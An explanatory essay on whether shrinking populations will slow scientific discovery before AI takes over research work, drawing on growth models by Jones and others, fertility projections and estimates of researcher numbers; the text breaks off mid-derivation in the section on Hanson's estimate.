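# Will population decline slow innovation before AI automates research?

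## Why would fewer people mean fewer discoveries, and how could AI change that?

Birth rates have fallen across most of the world, and many countries can expect smaller populations later this century. Economists who study long-run growth worry that this could slow the rise in living standards. Living standards rise over generations mainly because people find better ways of doing things, and a smaller population has fewer people to find them. Artificial intelligence (AI) could reduce or even eliminate this problem, since software already does some of the work of researchers and may come to do most of it.

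### Why the total number of researchers matters

Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike nearly everything else an economy produces. Giving a million workers a computer each means building a million computers, but a programmer has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it. The example comes from *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021), and most of this debate uses his models.

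Paul Romer won a Nobel prize in 2018 for working out what follows from the fact that ideas can be reused. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, explains this with a factory that makes 100 cars a day. A second factory with the same staff and machines would bring the total to 200, without anyone having to design the car again. Since doubling the workers and machines is enough to double output, doing that and also improving the design would more than double it.

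A worker's income therefore depends on the number of machines per worker and on the total number of ideas, not ideas per worker, so the size of the whole research effort matters to everyone. The relevant population is the world's, or at least that of the countries doing research at the frontier. As Jones points out, nobody believes that Luxembourg's economy grows only because of ideas from Luxembourg. Population decline in Italy or Japan matters here because it subtracts from the global total.

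### The demographic terms

The *total fertility rate* for a given year is the number of children a woman would have over her life if birth rates at each age stayed as they were that year. According to the website Economics Observatory, the world's rate fell from over five in the 1960s to around 2.25 in 2023.

*Replacement fertility* is the number of children per woman at which each generation replaces itself. It is about 2.1 in rich countries and slightly higher for the world as a whole, because more girls in poorer countries die before they can have children. Global fertility is close to replacement level, and by some calculations already below it. More than two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below replacement level.

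Populations keep growing for a time after fertility falls below replacement level because large young cohorts are still having children. This *population momentum* is the main reason United Nations projections put the peak in world population as late as the 2080s.

*Research intensity* is the share of a population that works in research and development (R&D). Jones put the world's full-time researchers at fewer than 10 million among more than 7 billion people, or one or two in every thousand. The number of researchers is population times research intensity, so a shrinking population can supply a growing research workforce for quite a while if a rising share of people go into research.

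The number of researchers in the United States has grown faster than the population because the share of people doing research, called research intensity, has risen. In Jones's accounting for the United States since the 1950s, income per person grew by about 2% a year. Rising research intensity contributed 0.7 percentage points of that, and population growth only 0.3. This split is rough, because Jones assumed how strongly ideas respond to the number of researchers and worked backwards to the rise in intensity. A share cannot rise forever, and once research intensity levels off, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population does.

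### The idea production function

Economists summarise the link between researchers and discovery in an equation, the *idea production function*:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, usually measured by how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital.
- S is research input, such as the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) is the return to adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.75, doubling their number raises growth by only 68%, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work.
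- β (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0, they don't.
- α (alpha) is a constant that sets the scale.

Other papers use different letters. Jones writes R where this equation has S, leaves out α, and elsewhere replaces β with φ, where φ = 1 − β, so φ = −1.4 means β = 2.4. Later in Jones's survey, α stands for a different quantity, the share of research tasks that machines have taken over.

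The equation has a simple long-run solution. Suppose S grows at a constant rate n, and ask what growth rate of technology, g, could persist. For g to stay constant, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant too. S^λ grows at the rate λn. A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg. The two cancel only if λn = βg, so

g = λn/β

If technology is growing faster than λn/β, A rises quickly, so ideas quickly get harder to find and growth slows back towards that rate. If technology is growing more slowly, the opposite happens. The eventual growth rate doesn't depend on α, so in this model a better-organised research system gives the world more technology at every date but doesn't make it grow faster in the long run.

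If λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research input grows at n = 4% a year, then technology grows at g = 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. Technology then doubles in about 55 years, during which the research workforce has to grow ninefold. Steady progress therefore requires the number of researchers to keep growing. If n falls to 2%, steady growth halves to about 0.6% a year. If the workforce stops growing, however large it is, steady growth is zero, although technology still improves at an ever slower pace. Jones shows that technology approaches a ceiling if the number of researchers shrinks indefinitely.

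### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

All of this depends on β being greater than zero. The best-known evidence is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020). The paper divides the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers and calls the result research productivity. If β were zero and λ were 1, this ratio would stay flat over time.

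Research productivity, meaning productivity growth per researcher, has fallen sharply in the United States. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides R&D spending for the whole US economy by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth was stable or falling. As a result, research productivity fell by a factor of 41, mostly because research effort rose. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. On these figures, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

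Because a whole economy may be too broad to measure this way, Bloom and colleagues also studied individual technologies. Their clearest example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold (8-fold with a narrower count of the relevant R&D, 26-fold with a broader one). They found similar declines in research productivity for corn, soybeans, wheat, new drugs and most measures of medical research. Research productivity for cotton, however, rose on one of their two measures.

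For the aggregate economy, their numbers give β = 3.4 if λ is 1. When they reran the analysis with λ = 0.75, research productivity fell by 4.1% a year instead of 5.3%, which implies a β of roughly 2.6, close to the 2.4 in the worked example. Nobody knows the right λ, but steady growth depends only on the ratio λ/β, which stays near 0.3 in all these cases because the estimate of β moves with λ.

The main challenge to Bloom and colleagues' work concerns what counts as an idea. They defined ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth, rather than observing them directly. They conceded that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If seed companies bred better corn every year and farmers didn't buy it, this method would show few new ideas.

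Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead. They linked US patents to census records of all private firms with employees, from 1977 onwards. Patents per dollar of R&D showed the familiar decline among publicly listed companies but rose across all firms. Additional R&D spending also seems to yield more patents than it used to. A 10% increase in a firm's R&D spending was associated with 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016. Growth in a firm's patents still goes along with growth in its sales per worker, as it did in the 1980s, but the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has weakened. Asterisk attributes this to changes in markets, where more productive firms no longer take customers from less productive ones as readily as they used to.

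Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and firms may become more or less willing to patent for legal and strategic reasons. But if their result is entirely right, how would it affect the argument about population?

The patent evidence shows less than the paper's title suggests. In Romer's original model, where β is zero, each researcher produces new ideas in proportion to the existing stock of ideas. If each researcher instead produces a *constant* number of new ideas, those ideas are a shrinking percentage of the stock as it grows, which corresponds to β = 1 (with λ = 1). If the number per researcher rises slowly, β is somewhere between 0 and 1. The patent evidence therefore favours a β well below 2.4, which would make any slowdown milder and more gradual, but not the β of zero that would let a constant research workforce sustain constant growth. Even with β at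 zero, the equation reduces to growth = α · S^λ, so fewer researchers would still mean slower growth, though how much slower remains an open question.

### Where AI enters

In the equation, S can include work done by machines as well as people. Microscopes, DNA sequencers and computers have been taking over research tasks for a century or more, and AI can extend this to the thinking. S can therefore stand for *effective research input*, the combined work of human researchers and AI, measured in human researchers. If an AI system does what 1,000 researchers would have done, S rises by 1,000.

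Counted this way, AI can overtake people abruptly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that human research effort was growing by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive work of AI systems was growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. AI could catch up quickly even if it grew far more slowly. If it supplied 1% as much research work as people do and its contribution doubled every year, it would match a constant human workforce in under seven years. Losing about 1% of human researchers a year would have little effect by comparison.

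The weakness of this sum is that it treats an hour of AI work as a replacement for an hour of human work on any task, when research consists of many different tasks that depend on each other. *Research automation* means AI doing tasks that researchers now do. It is *partial* if people still do some of those tasks and *full* if people don't need to do any.

Automating all of research would speed it up far more than automating most of it. If a project takes a team ten months and AI does nine months' worth of the work instantly, the team still needs one month for the rest. It can then complete ten times as many projects, as if the research workforce had grown tenfold. Making the AI even faster adds nothing after that, and output again depends on how many people are available for the remaining tenth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) calls the tasks that still need people weak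 links. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025), AI's effect on a field depends on the share of its research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are in the rest. A forecast based only on how capable the models are leaves out much of this.

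Charles Jones's 2021 survey also contains a version of the model in which machines can partly make up for scarce people. With λ = 1, steady growth is n/(β − s), where s is the automated share of research tasks. For β = 2.4 and n = 1%, automating half the tasks raises growth from 0.42% to 0.53% a year. If n is zero, growth is still zero, because this version assumes that the stock of research machines grows only as fast as the economy. AI has been growing far faster than that, so the formula probably understates growth over the next few decades. When machines replace people in every task, in making goods as well as in research, the same model has no steady state, and growth accelerates until the ideas run out.

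Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulated an economy in which automation helps produce the ideas that lead to more automation. Explosive growth takes decades to arrive in all their scenarios because of the weak links. With full automation, income in their model becomes infinite in about two centuries. If people keep some tasks permanently, growth eventually slows. But they calibrated the model to past automation, using the computer industry's record for the scenario where AI breaks with history. AI may well move faster than any of these precedents.

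### Two processes at very different speeds

A *demographic slowdown* is a fall in the rate of innovation caused by the number of researchers growing more slowly or shrinking. It would unfold over decades, and much of it is predictable because everyone who will be a 25-year-old researcher in 2050 is already alive. Demographers can count these people, though nobody can say how many will choose research. AI, by contrast, changes noticeably within a year, and informed people disagree by decades about when it will be able to do a researcher's whole job.

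The outcome therefore depends on whether AI takes over most research before the number of researchers begins to fall. If it does, effective research input keeps rising and the decline in human researchers will matter little. If there is an *AI stall* instead, meaning a halt or a delay of decades in AI's progress towards doing research, the pace of discovery will still depend on the number of human researchers. In a middle case, AI does most research tasks but people remain essential to a few, and the supply of those people is shrinking.

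## When would the number of researchers start to fall?

A fall in births takes decades to affect the number of researchers. Annual births worldwide peaked at about 145 million around 2012 and have since dropped to roughly 130 million. People usually enter research between 25 and 30 and stay until 65 or later, so those born in 2012 will start around 2040 and won't retire until the late 2070s. When the number of researchers peaks depends on future births, the number of adults of research age and, most of all, the share of those adults who do research.

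### Why the population forecasts differ by thirty years

Most work on the subject starts from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which is still the latest edition. It projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, some thirty years sooner. A 2020 study by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, put the peak at 9.7 billion in 2064, according to the advocacy group Population Connection.

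Much of the press coverage of *Terra Incognita* focused on the claim that humanity is already below replacement fertility. The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* explains the calculation. Worldwide, about 1.08 boys are born for every girl, so women need 2.08 births on average to have one daughter. Only about 94% of girls live to reproductive age, which raises the replacement rate to 2.08 / 0.94 = 2.21. The article estimates actual world fertility at 2.18.

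A gap of 0.03 is smaller than the likely error in counting births in countries with poor records, so nobody can be sure when the world's fertility rate fell below the replacement rate, or whether it has. Fernández-Villaverde suggested 2023 in his interview with Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. The exact year hardly affects the date of the population peak. The UN's model already allows for child deaths and the ratio of boys to girls, so a higher replacement rate doesn't change its forecast.

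Birth counts are a more serious problem for the UN's forecasts. The author Edward Conard, summarising *Terra Incognita*, reports that births in 2024 fell short of the UN's forecast in 33 of the 37 countries with the most reliable records. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, puts the shortfall across 37 countries at 1.65 million births, or 9.3%. In Colombia, an extreme case, the UN estimated 705,000 births but officials counted 510,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *The world’s birthrate may already be below replacement level*.

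Still, this overcount can explain only a little of the disagreement. An extra 1.65 million births a year for thirty years adds up to about 50 million people. The UN projects about 9.8 billion people in the mid-2050s, some 800 million more than Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick do. Births would have to be about 27 million a year below the UN's projection for three decades to produce that gap, which is a fifth of all births. Overcounts in countries without good records may explain some of the gap, but most of it must come from different assumptions about future fertility.

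The United Nations estimates that population momentum, the growth built into today's youthful age structure, will by itself add about 1.4 billion people by 2054. That would bring the total to 9.6 billion even if fertility went straight to replacement level and stayed there. The population can peak at 9 billion only if fertility soon drops well below replacement level in most of the world.

The UN expects global fertility to fall more slowly than IHME does, from 2.2 children per woman in 2024 to 1.8 by 2100 (Università Cattolica, 2025). Aris notes that the UN's central projection doesn't reach replacement level for another two decades. IHME projects 1.83 as early as 2050 and 1.59 by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps near 1.5 in Northern Europe, and that only very religious societies will hold at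 1.8.

The UN also expects fertility to recover in some countries where it is very low, but a forecasting model trained on fertility records up to 2023 projects fewer recoveries. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares the two sets of projections for 130 countries and territories. In 44 of them, fertility was below 1.5 births per woman in 2023. The UN projects that nine of these will return to 1.5 or more by 2038, while the model projects that none will. Among 43 places with moderately low fertility, the model projects that fourteen will fall below 1.5 by 2038, compared with seven in the UN's projections. The model does project a small average rise in the 44 lowest-fertility countries, but not enough to bring any of them up to 1.5.

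The UN's revisions to its projections also suggest an earlier peak. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, the UN projected in 2019 that the population would be 10.9 billion in 2100 and still growing. In 2022 it projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and in 2024 a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. Ten years ago the UN put the chance of a peak this century at 30%, and it now puts it at 80%. The mid-2080s therefore look like the late end of the plausible range. The 2056 date depends on present trends continuing and on a large fall in births in Africa within a generation. A peak in the 2060s seems a fair middle guess.

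### Will low fertility last?

Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, ask whether birth rates might recover. They separate two measures that often differ. The total fertility rate describes a single year, while the cohort rate counts the children that women born in a given year end up having. The cohort rate determines how large the next generation is.

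When women postpone having children, the yearly fertility rate drops even if they eventually have as many as before, because births that would have happened this year move to later years. If the average age at childbirth rises by 0.1 years each year, the yearly rate is about 10% too low. For women who will eventually have 1.5 children each, the yearly rate would then be 1.35. It returns to 1.5 when the postponement ends.

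Some rebound is therefore likely, but it would be a correction to the measurement and wouldn't bring fertility back to replacement level. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small recovery of this kind, but little more unless society changes greatly. They cite a similar assessment by Geruso and Spears. In their own statistical analysis of 236 countries since 1950, they find a country-specific downward trend in 219, and none where that trend is levelling off.

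The best reason to expect a real recovery is that some groups, usually religious ones, still have large families. If their children stay, these groups will eventually outnumber everyone else, but this would take a long time. Suppose such a group makes up 1% of the population and grows by 2% a year while everyone else declines by 1% a year. Even if nobody leaves, the group needs about 150 years to become half the population. Its growth could determine the size of the population in 2200 but would have little effect on the number of researchers in 2070.

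*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) showed that the size at which the world's population eventually settles depends on when fertility starts to rise towards replacement level. If fertility never rises, the period with more than 2 billion people alive will have lasted only about 400 years.

Changes in fertility can have almost no effect on the number of researchers over the next few decades. In *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, Kuruc (2026) calculates that a 10% drop in births would cut the US population in 2050 by only 2.5%, because about three-quarters of that population will be over 24 and so have already been born. The drop would not reduce the number of adults of research age.

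### From births to adults of research age

The number of people aged 25 to 64 grows as long as more people turn 25 each year than turn 65 or die between those ages. Everyone who will turn 25 or 65 by 2050 was born by 2025, so we can predict most of the change up to 2050 from birth records.

Roughly 130 million people were born in 2025, and perhaps 123 million of them will survive to join the 25-to-64 age group in 2050. About 135 million people were born in 1985, and around 100 million of them will leave the group that year by turning 65. Some 15 million more people in the group will die. The group will therefore lose about 115 million people, slightly fewer than it gains, so it will still be growing slowly. If births keep falling quickly after 2025, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's path requires, the group will peak soon after 2050.

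The research-age population peaks later on the UN's path, in which births stay fairly flat until mid-century. The UN expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to peak in the late 2050s, at about 2.2 billion. The midpoint of the 25–64 age range is about twelve years higher, so the research-age population should peak around 2070. On either path, the research-age population stops growing before the total population does, because the number of old people keeps rising for longer.

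The same comparison of birth cohorts gives approximate dates for separate parts of the world.

| Region | Peak in the population aged 25–64 |
|---|---|
| Europe | 2010s |
| China | about now |
| India | around 2050 |
| United States | no peak before the 2050s if immigration continues |
| Africa | after 2100 |
| World | soon after 2050, or around 2070 on the UN's path |

China's peak is unusually sharp because births surged after the famine of 1959–61. Few babies were born during the famine, so few Chinese people have turned 65 in the last couple of years. But about 25 million people were born in 1962, and they turn 65 in 2027. Only about 16 million people were born in 2002 to replace them at 25. Births then fell from about 18 million in 2016 to 9 million in 2023, so the number of Chinese 25-year-olds will halve between 2041 and 2048.

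The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) reports that China is projected to lose 155.8 million people over 25 years. The population aged 25 to 64 should shrink by more, something like 190 million, because the number of people over 65 is rising. The UN expects China's total population to fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow*.

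The American figure depends on immigration. The United Nations projects that the US population will grow through 2054, but births are below replacement level, so a long period of restricted immigration would make the number of working-age adults peak much sooner.

### Countries that do the most research shrink first

UNESCO's 2021 science report counted 8.85 million researchers in 2018, in full-time equivalents (two people who each spend half their time on research count as one). The number had grown by 13.7% in four years, or 3.3% a year, about three times as fast as the world's population. If that pace has continued, there are now around 11 million.

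Researchers are very unevenly spread across the world. In 2018 the European Union had a little under a quarter of them, China about a fifth and the United States about a sixth. Japan, South Korea and Russia, whose populations are all shrinking, had much of the rest. The United States has about one researcher for every 200 people, India has about one for every 4,000, and sub-Saharan Africa has even fewer per person.

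The world's adult population is growing in places where few people do research. The IMF expects Africa's share of the world's population to rise from 19% to 26% by 2050. Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population* lists 64 countries and territories whose populations have already peaked, including most of Europe, China and Japan.

About 6 million of today's researchers work in rich countries and Russia, 3 million in China and 2 million everywhere else. The UN projects that by 2050 the population aged 25 to 64 will fall by about 10% in the rich countries and Russia and by more than a fifth in China, and will grow by about 40% in the rest of the world. If the share of this age group working as researchers stayed the same in each of the three groups, a rough calculation gives about 10.5 million researchers in 2050, slightly fewer than today's 11 million, even though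 the world would have a fifth more adults.

On demography alone, the number of researchers would already have roughly stopped growing, though the global population curve doesn't show this. Nearly all future growth in the research workforce therefore has to come from a rising share of people doing research.

### What has driven growth in researcher numbers so far

That share has been rising for a long time. Worldwide, the number of researchers grew by 3.3% a year between 2014 and 2018 while population grew by 1.1%, so the share must have grown by about 2% a year.

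Jones's breakdown of US income growth suggests a similar rate. Jones attributes 0.7 percentage points of annual growth to rising research intensity, 0.3 to population growth, 0.5 to better education, 0.2 to a larger share of people having jobs, and 0.3 to better use of people and capital, for instance as professions that had excluded women and Black Americans opened to them.

Population growth thus supplied 15% of the total. Jones applies the same multiplier to a 1% rise in researchers whether it comes from more people or from a higher share of people doing research (intensity), so intensity must have grown a little more than twice as fast as population. The US population grew by about 1% a year, which puts intensity growth at a little over 2% a year. That figure depends on Jones's assumptions, but the UNESCO count, which doesn't rely on a growth model, gives about the same rate for the world.

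Growth of 2% a year in research intensity can offset population decline of up to about 2% a year. At a fertility rate of 1.5 in a rich country, each generation is 1.5 / 2.1 = 71% the size of the one before. With generations thirty years apart, the population eventually falls by about 1.1% a year. At a fertility rate of 1.2 it falls by about 1.9% a year, and at 1.0 by about 2.5%. So if intensity kept growing at its past rate, the number of researchers would keep rising even if fertility worldwide fell to Northern European levels, and would fall only if it dropped to East Asian levels.

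### How far can research intensity rise?

If US research intensity started at 1% and kept growing by 2% a year, it would reach about 6% after 90 years, since 1.02^90 is about 6. This calculation doesn't show that such sustained growth is likely.

Roughly 1% of American workers do research, which is closer to half a percent of the whole population. South Korea, which is at or near the top of the OECD's rankings, has about 17 researchers per thousand workers, or 1.7%. The United States would reach that level after about 27 years of 2% growth. For the other 63 years, its share would be higher than any country has reached so far, ending at more than three times South Korea's present share.

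Steady percentage growth also gets harder as the share of workers in research rises. When the share is 1%, 2% growth means moving an extra 0.02% of all workers into research each year. When the share nears 6%, it means moving an extra 0.12% each year. Research has to compete for clever graduates with other employers, including hospitals, which will need more doctors and nurses as the population ages. If the share rose by only 0.02 percentage points a year, going from 1% to 6% would take 250 years.

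The rich countries could plausibly get near South Korea's research intensity by mid-century, which would add perhaps 70% to their researcher numbers before accounting for population decline. China could multiply its intensity by 2.5 just by catching up with the rich countries and Russia, since it has about 3.6 researchers per thousand people aged 25 to 64 and they have almost 9. India and Africa could multiply theirs many times over.

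#### Would the extra researchers be any good?

Economists often worry that a country already employs its best researchers and that each further expansion would draw on less able people. How much this costs depends on how unequal research ability is. Suppose ability follows a Pareto distribution, the pattern in which a small minority accounts for a large part of the total, as with wealth or scientific citations. Suppose too that research takes people strictly in order of ability. Then the total output of the top fraction p of the population is proportional to

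p^(1 − 1/a)

where a smaller a means more inequality. With a = 2 the exponent is one half, so six times as many researchers would do only 2.4 times as much. With a = 1.5 they would do 1.8 times as much.

A larger population doesn't have this problem, since it brings more geniuses along with more of everybody else. Counting researchers therefore overstates the growth in research input when that growth comes from rising intensity. With a = 2, intensity growing at 2% a year raises effective research input by only about 1% a year. A population with a fertility rate of 1.5 shrinks slightly faster than that, at 1.1% a year, so by this measure research input would fall while the number of researchers was still rising.

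But the assumption that the most able people become researchers first is badly wrong. Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patent records to tax records in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019) and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in early test scores explained less than half of the gap between rich and poor. They estimated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families.

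If talent is wasted in a rich country with good schools, far more must be wasted in places where many children never finish secondary school. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, regards reducing this waste as the main way to keep progress going, and calls for "radically reduced discrimination in the global opportunity to innovate". A bright student in Lagos who becomes a chemist adds to the number of researchers and probably raises their average ability too. The objection about quality is therefore strong for a country like South Korea, which already educates almost everyone and sends a large share of them into research, but weak for India or Nigeria.

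However, this reserve of talent will not automatically become researchers. Population Connection's *Experts* quotes a projection that sub-Saharan Africa's working-age population will rise from 580 million today to 1.1 billion by 2050 and 1.9 billion by 2100. If the region had China's present research intensity in 2100, it would have about 5 million researchers, nearly half as many as the whole world has now. But the same article quotes an estimate that 93% of working-age Nigerians are unemployed or in informal work. China built its research workforce over decades of very fast economic growth, and few African countries are on a similar path. Migration is quicker, since a Nigerian chemist can work in Boston, but it depends on rich countries letting people in.

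#### Longer careers

Researchers could also retire later. If careers run from 25 to 65, moving retirement to 70 lengthens them from 40 years to 45, which would make an otherwise constant workforce 12.5% larger. If the number of researchers is falling by 1% a year, that would offset about twelve years of decline. Each increase in the retirement age produces only a one-time gain.

There are two reasons to discount the gain from retiring at 70. Kenny argues that innovation per researcher is dropping as researchers get older, so the extra five years may be less productive than average. Kenny also points out that newcomers need longer to reach the frontier of knowledge because there is more to learn. If the starting age for independent research rose from 25 to 30, that would cancel the whole gain.

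### The likely date of the peak

The rough calculation above, which uses 6 million researchers in rich countries and Russia, 3 million in China and 2 million elsewhere, can be extended to 2075. The UN projects that between 2050 and 2075 the population aged 25 to 64 will fall by about a further 12% in rich countries and Russia and by about 40% in China, and grow by about 8% in the rest of the world. The last two rows of the table assume that China reaches the rich countries' present research intensity by 2050 and stays there, and that the rich countries raise theirs by 1% a year until 2050 and then stop.

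| Research intensity | Researchers now | 2050 | 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same everywhere | 11 million | 10.5 million | 9 million |
| China catches up, and the rest of the world doubles its intensity by 2075 | 11 million | 17 million | 16 million |
| China catches up, and the rest of the world reaches China's present intensity by 2075 | 11 million | 19 million | 24 million |

If births match the level that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect, the numbers in the 2050 column would barely change, because the people who will be adults then are already alive. The numbers in the 2075 column would be about 15% lower.

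The first row is useful as a warning but is a poor forecast, because research intensity has been rising for as long as anyone has measured it. In the second row, the number of researchers peaks around 2050, when China has finished catching up and the small generation born there in the 2020s begins to replace the large ones born in the 1980s and 1990s. In the third row, the number doesn't peak before 2075 on the UN's population path, but with fewer births it would probably peak during the 2070s. This row assumes that India, Africa and the rest of the developing world raise their research intensity almost fivefold in fifty years, a rate of growth that China has achieved but they have not yet.

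The number of researchers would most likely peak in the 2050s or 2060s, with a reasonable range of about 2045 to 2085. The peak could come in the mid-2040s if research intensity levels off early, because governments cut science budgets or ageing countries send their graduates into health care. If India and then Africa build large research systems, it could come in the 2080s or even after 2100. Growth in the number of researchers would slow well before the peak, probably from the 2030s onwards, as China's adult population shrinks and its research intensity approaches that of the rich countries.

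## How fast would discovery slow once researcher numbers stop growing?

Discovery would probably start to slow well before the number of researchers peaks, which will most likely be in the 2050s or 2060s. In the earlier worked example, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, research input has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing by 1.25% a year. Researcher numbers were already growing by less than 4% a year in the mid-2010s.

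### If the number of researchers stays constant

Suppose the number of researchers stops growing while technology is advancing by 1.25% a year. S^λ is then constant, so the growth rate shrinks along with A^(−β), at the rate βg:

dg/dt = −βg²

If growth starts at g0, the solution is

g(t) = g0 / (1 + β·g0·t)

Here β·g0 is 2.4 × 1.25% = 3% a year, so growth halves after 1/0.03 = 33 years. The next halving takes another 67 years, because when technology advances more slowly, the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises more slowly. After a century, growth has fallen to 0.31% a year and technology has reached 1.8 times its starting level, compared with 3.5 times if growth had stayed at 1.25%.

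### If the number of researchers falls

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, solved the same equation for a shrinking population. If the number of researchers falls at a constant rate η (eta), technology can never rise above its starting level multiplied by

[1 + β·g0/(λη)]^(1/β)

If η is 1% a year, β·g0/(λη) is 0.03/0.0075 = 4, so technology would never exceed 5^(1/2.4) = 1.96 times its starting level. All later discoveries combined would equal 54 years of progress at the old rate. A constant number of researchers would reach the same level in 133 years and then go further.

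It takes a long time for the constant and shrinking workforces to produce very different results:

| Years after growth in researcher numbers ends | Technology growth, constant number | Technology growth, number falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 0.96% | 0.90% |
| 30 | 0.66% | 0.55% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 0.38% |
| 100 | 0.31% | 0.19% |

After 30 years with a shrinking workforce, growth has dropped by 0.70 percentage points. It would have dropped by 0.59 points with a constant workforce, so about 85% of the slowdown comes from the end of growth in researcher numbers and 15% from their decline. The end of growth matters more because going from 4% growth to zero is a much bigger change than going from zero to a 1% decline.

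Bringing fertility back to replacement level would therefore prevent only a small part of the slowdown. At best, it would produce the growth rates in the middle column. To keep technology growing at 1.25%, the number of researchers would have to double about every 18 years, and no birth rate that anyone expects would achieve that.

### What this implies for 2050 and 2075

In reality, the number of researchers will level off gradually. We can apply the same equation to the previous section's scenarios for research intensity, assuming that technology now grows by 1.25% a year.

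| Research intensity | Researchers in 2050 and 2075 | Technology growth in 2050 | Technology growth in 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same everywhere | 10.5 million, 9 million | 0.71% | 0.45% |
| China catches up, and the rest of the world doubles its intensity by 2075 | 17 million, 16 million | 0.94% | 0.58% |
| China catches up, and the rest of the world reaches China's present intensity by 2075 | 19 million, 24 million | 1.00% | 0.72% |

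In the last row, the number of researchers more than doubles from today's 11 million and is still rising in 2075, yet technology growth falls by over 40%. Workforce growth of 1% or 2% a year is too slow to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

These figures leave out AI and count every new researcher as equal to a current one. They also depend on the starting growth rate. If technology is growing by only 1% a year when the workforce stops growing, the first halving takes 42 years instead of 33.

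### How much depends on β

The biggest uncertainty is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The next table repeats the calculation for four pairs of λ and β values: Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy (with λ = 1), the worked example, a constant number of new ideas per researcher (β = 1), and Romer's original model (β = 0). The last two columns assume that the number of researchers falls by 1% a year.

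| Values | Years for growth to halve, constant number | Growth after 30 years, constant number | Growth after 30 years, falling number | All future progress, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 3.4 | 24 | 0.55% | 0.44% | 39 |
| λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 | 33 | 0.66% | 0.55% | 54 |
| λ = 1, β = 1 | 80 | 0.91% | 0.70% | 65 |
| λ = 1, β = 0 | never | 1.25% | 0.93% | 100 |

If β is zero, the slowdown begins only when the number of researchers falls. If β is 1, the end of growth in researcher numbers still accounts for about 60% of the slowdown after 30 years. If β is low, as Fort and colleagues' patent evidence suggests, more of the slowdown would come from the decline in researcher numbers. Even if β is zero, a workforce that shrinks forever makes only a limited amount of further progress.

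### Could a society reverse the decline later?

Jones calls the long-run result an "Empty Planet", in which living standards level off while the population dwindles towards zero. If incomes start out growing by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, income per person ends up only 60–90% higher than today. When Jones lets people in the model choose how many children to have, they have too few, because they ignore the ideas that their children will contribute to everyone else. With Jones's numbers, the population falls by 0.5% a year, while the policy that is best for each generation would eventually make it grow by 1.16% a year. If society waits to adopt the best policy until productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1% a year, the population still shrinks and living standards stagnate. By then, there is so much knowledge relative to the population that the ideas from extra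 children no longer justify the resources needed to raise them.

This trap is a long way off. Under Jones's equations, reaching the 0.1% threshold would take almost 240 years if productivity growth started at 1% a year and the population fell by 0.5% a year. The world would have lost about 70% of its people by then. The result is a good reason not to assume that later generations can always undo a decline, but it doesn't make higher birth rates urgent this century. Jones also says the paper isn't a forecast, and mentions AI as one thing that could keep living standards rising as the population falls.

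### Hanson's estimate of the innovation that is left

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a simpler estimate in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He assumes that the amount of innovation in any period is proportional to the world's total economic output in that period. He also assumes that the economy doubles every D years until the population peaks, then halves every H years forever. The shrinking economy's total output is finite even over an infinite future, so we can calculate how long a growing economy would take to produce the same amount.

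Measured in years of output at the peak, the shrinking economy produces H/ln 2 in all. The growing economy produces D·(2^(T/D) − 1)/ln 2 in T years. Setting the two equal gives

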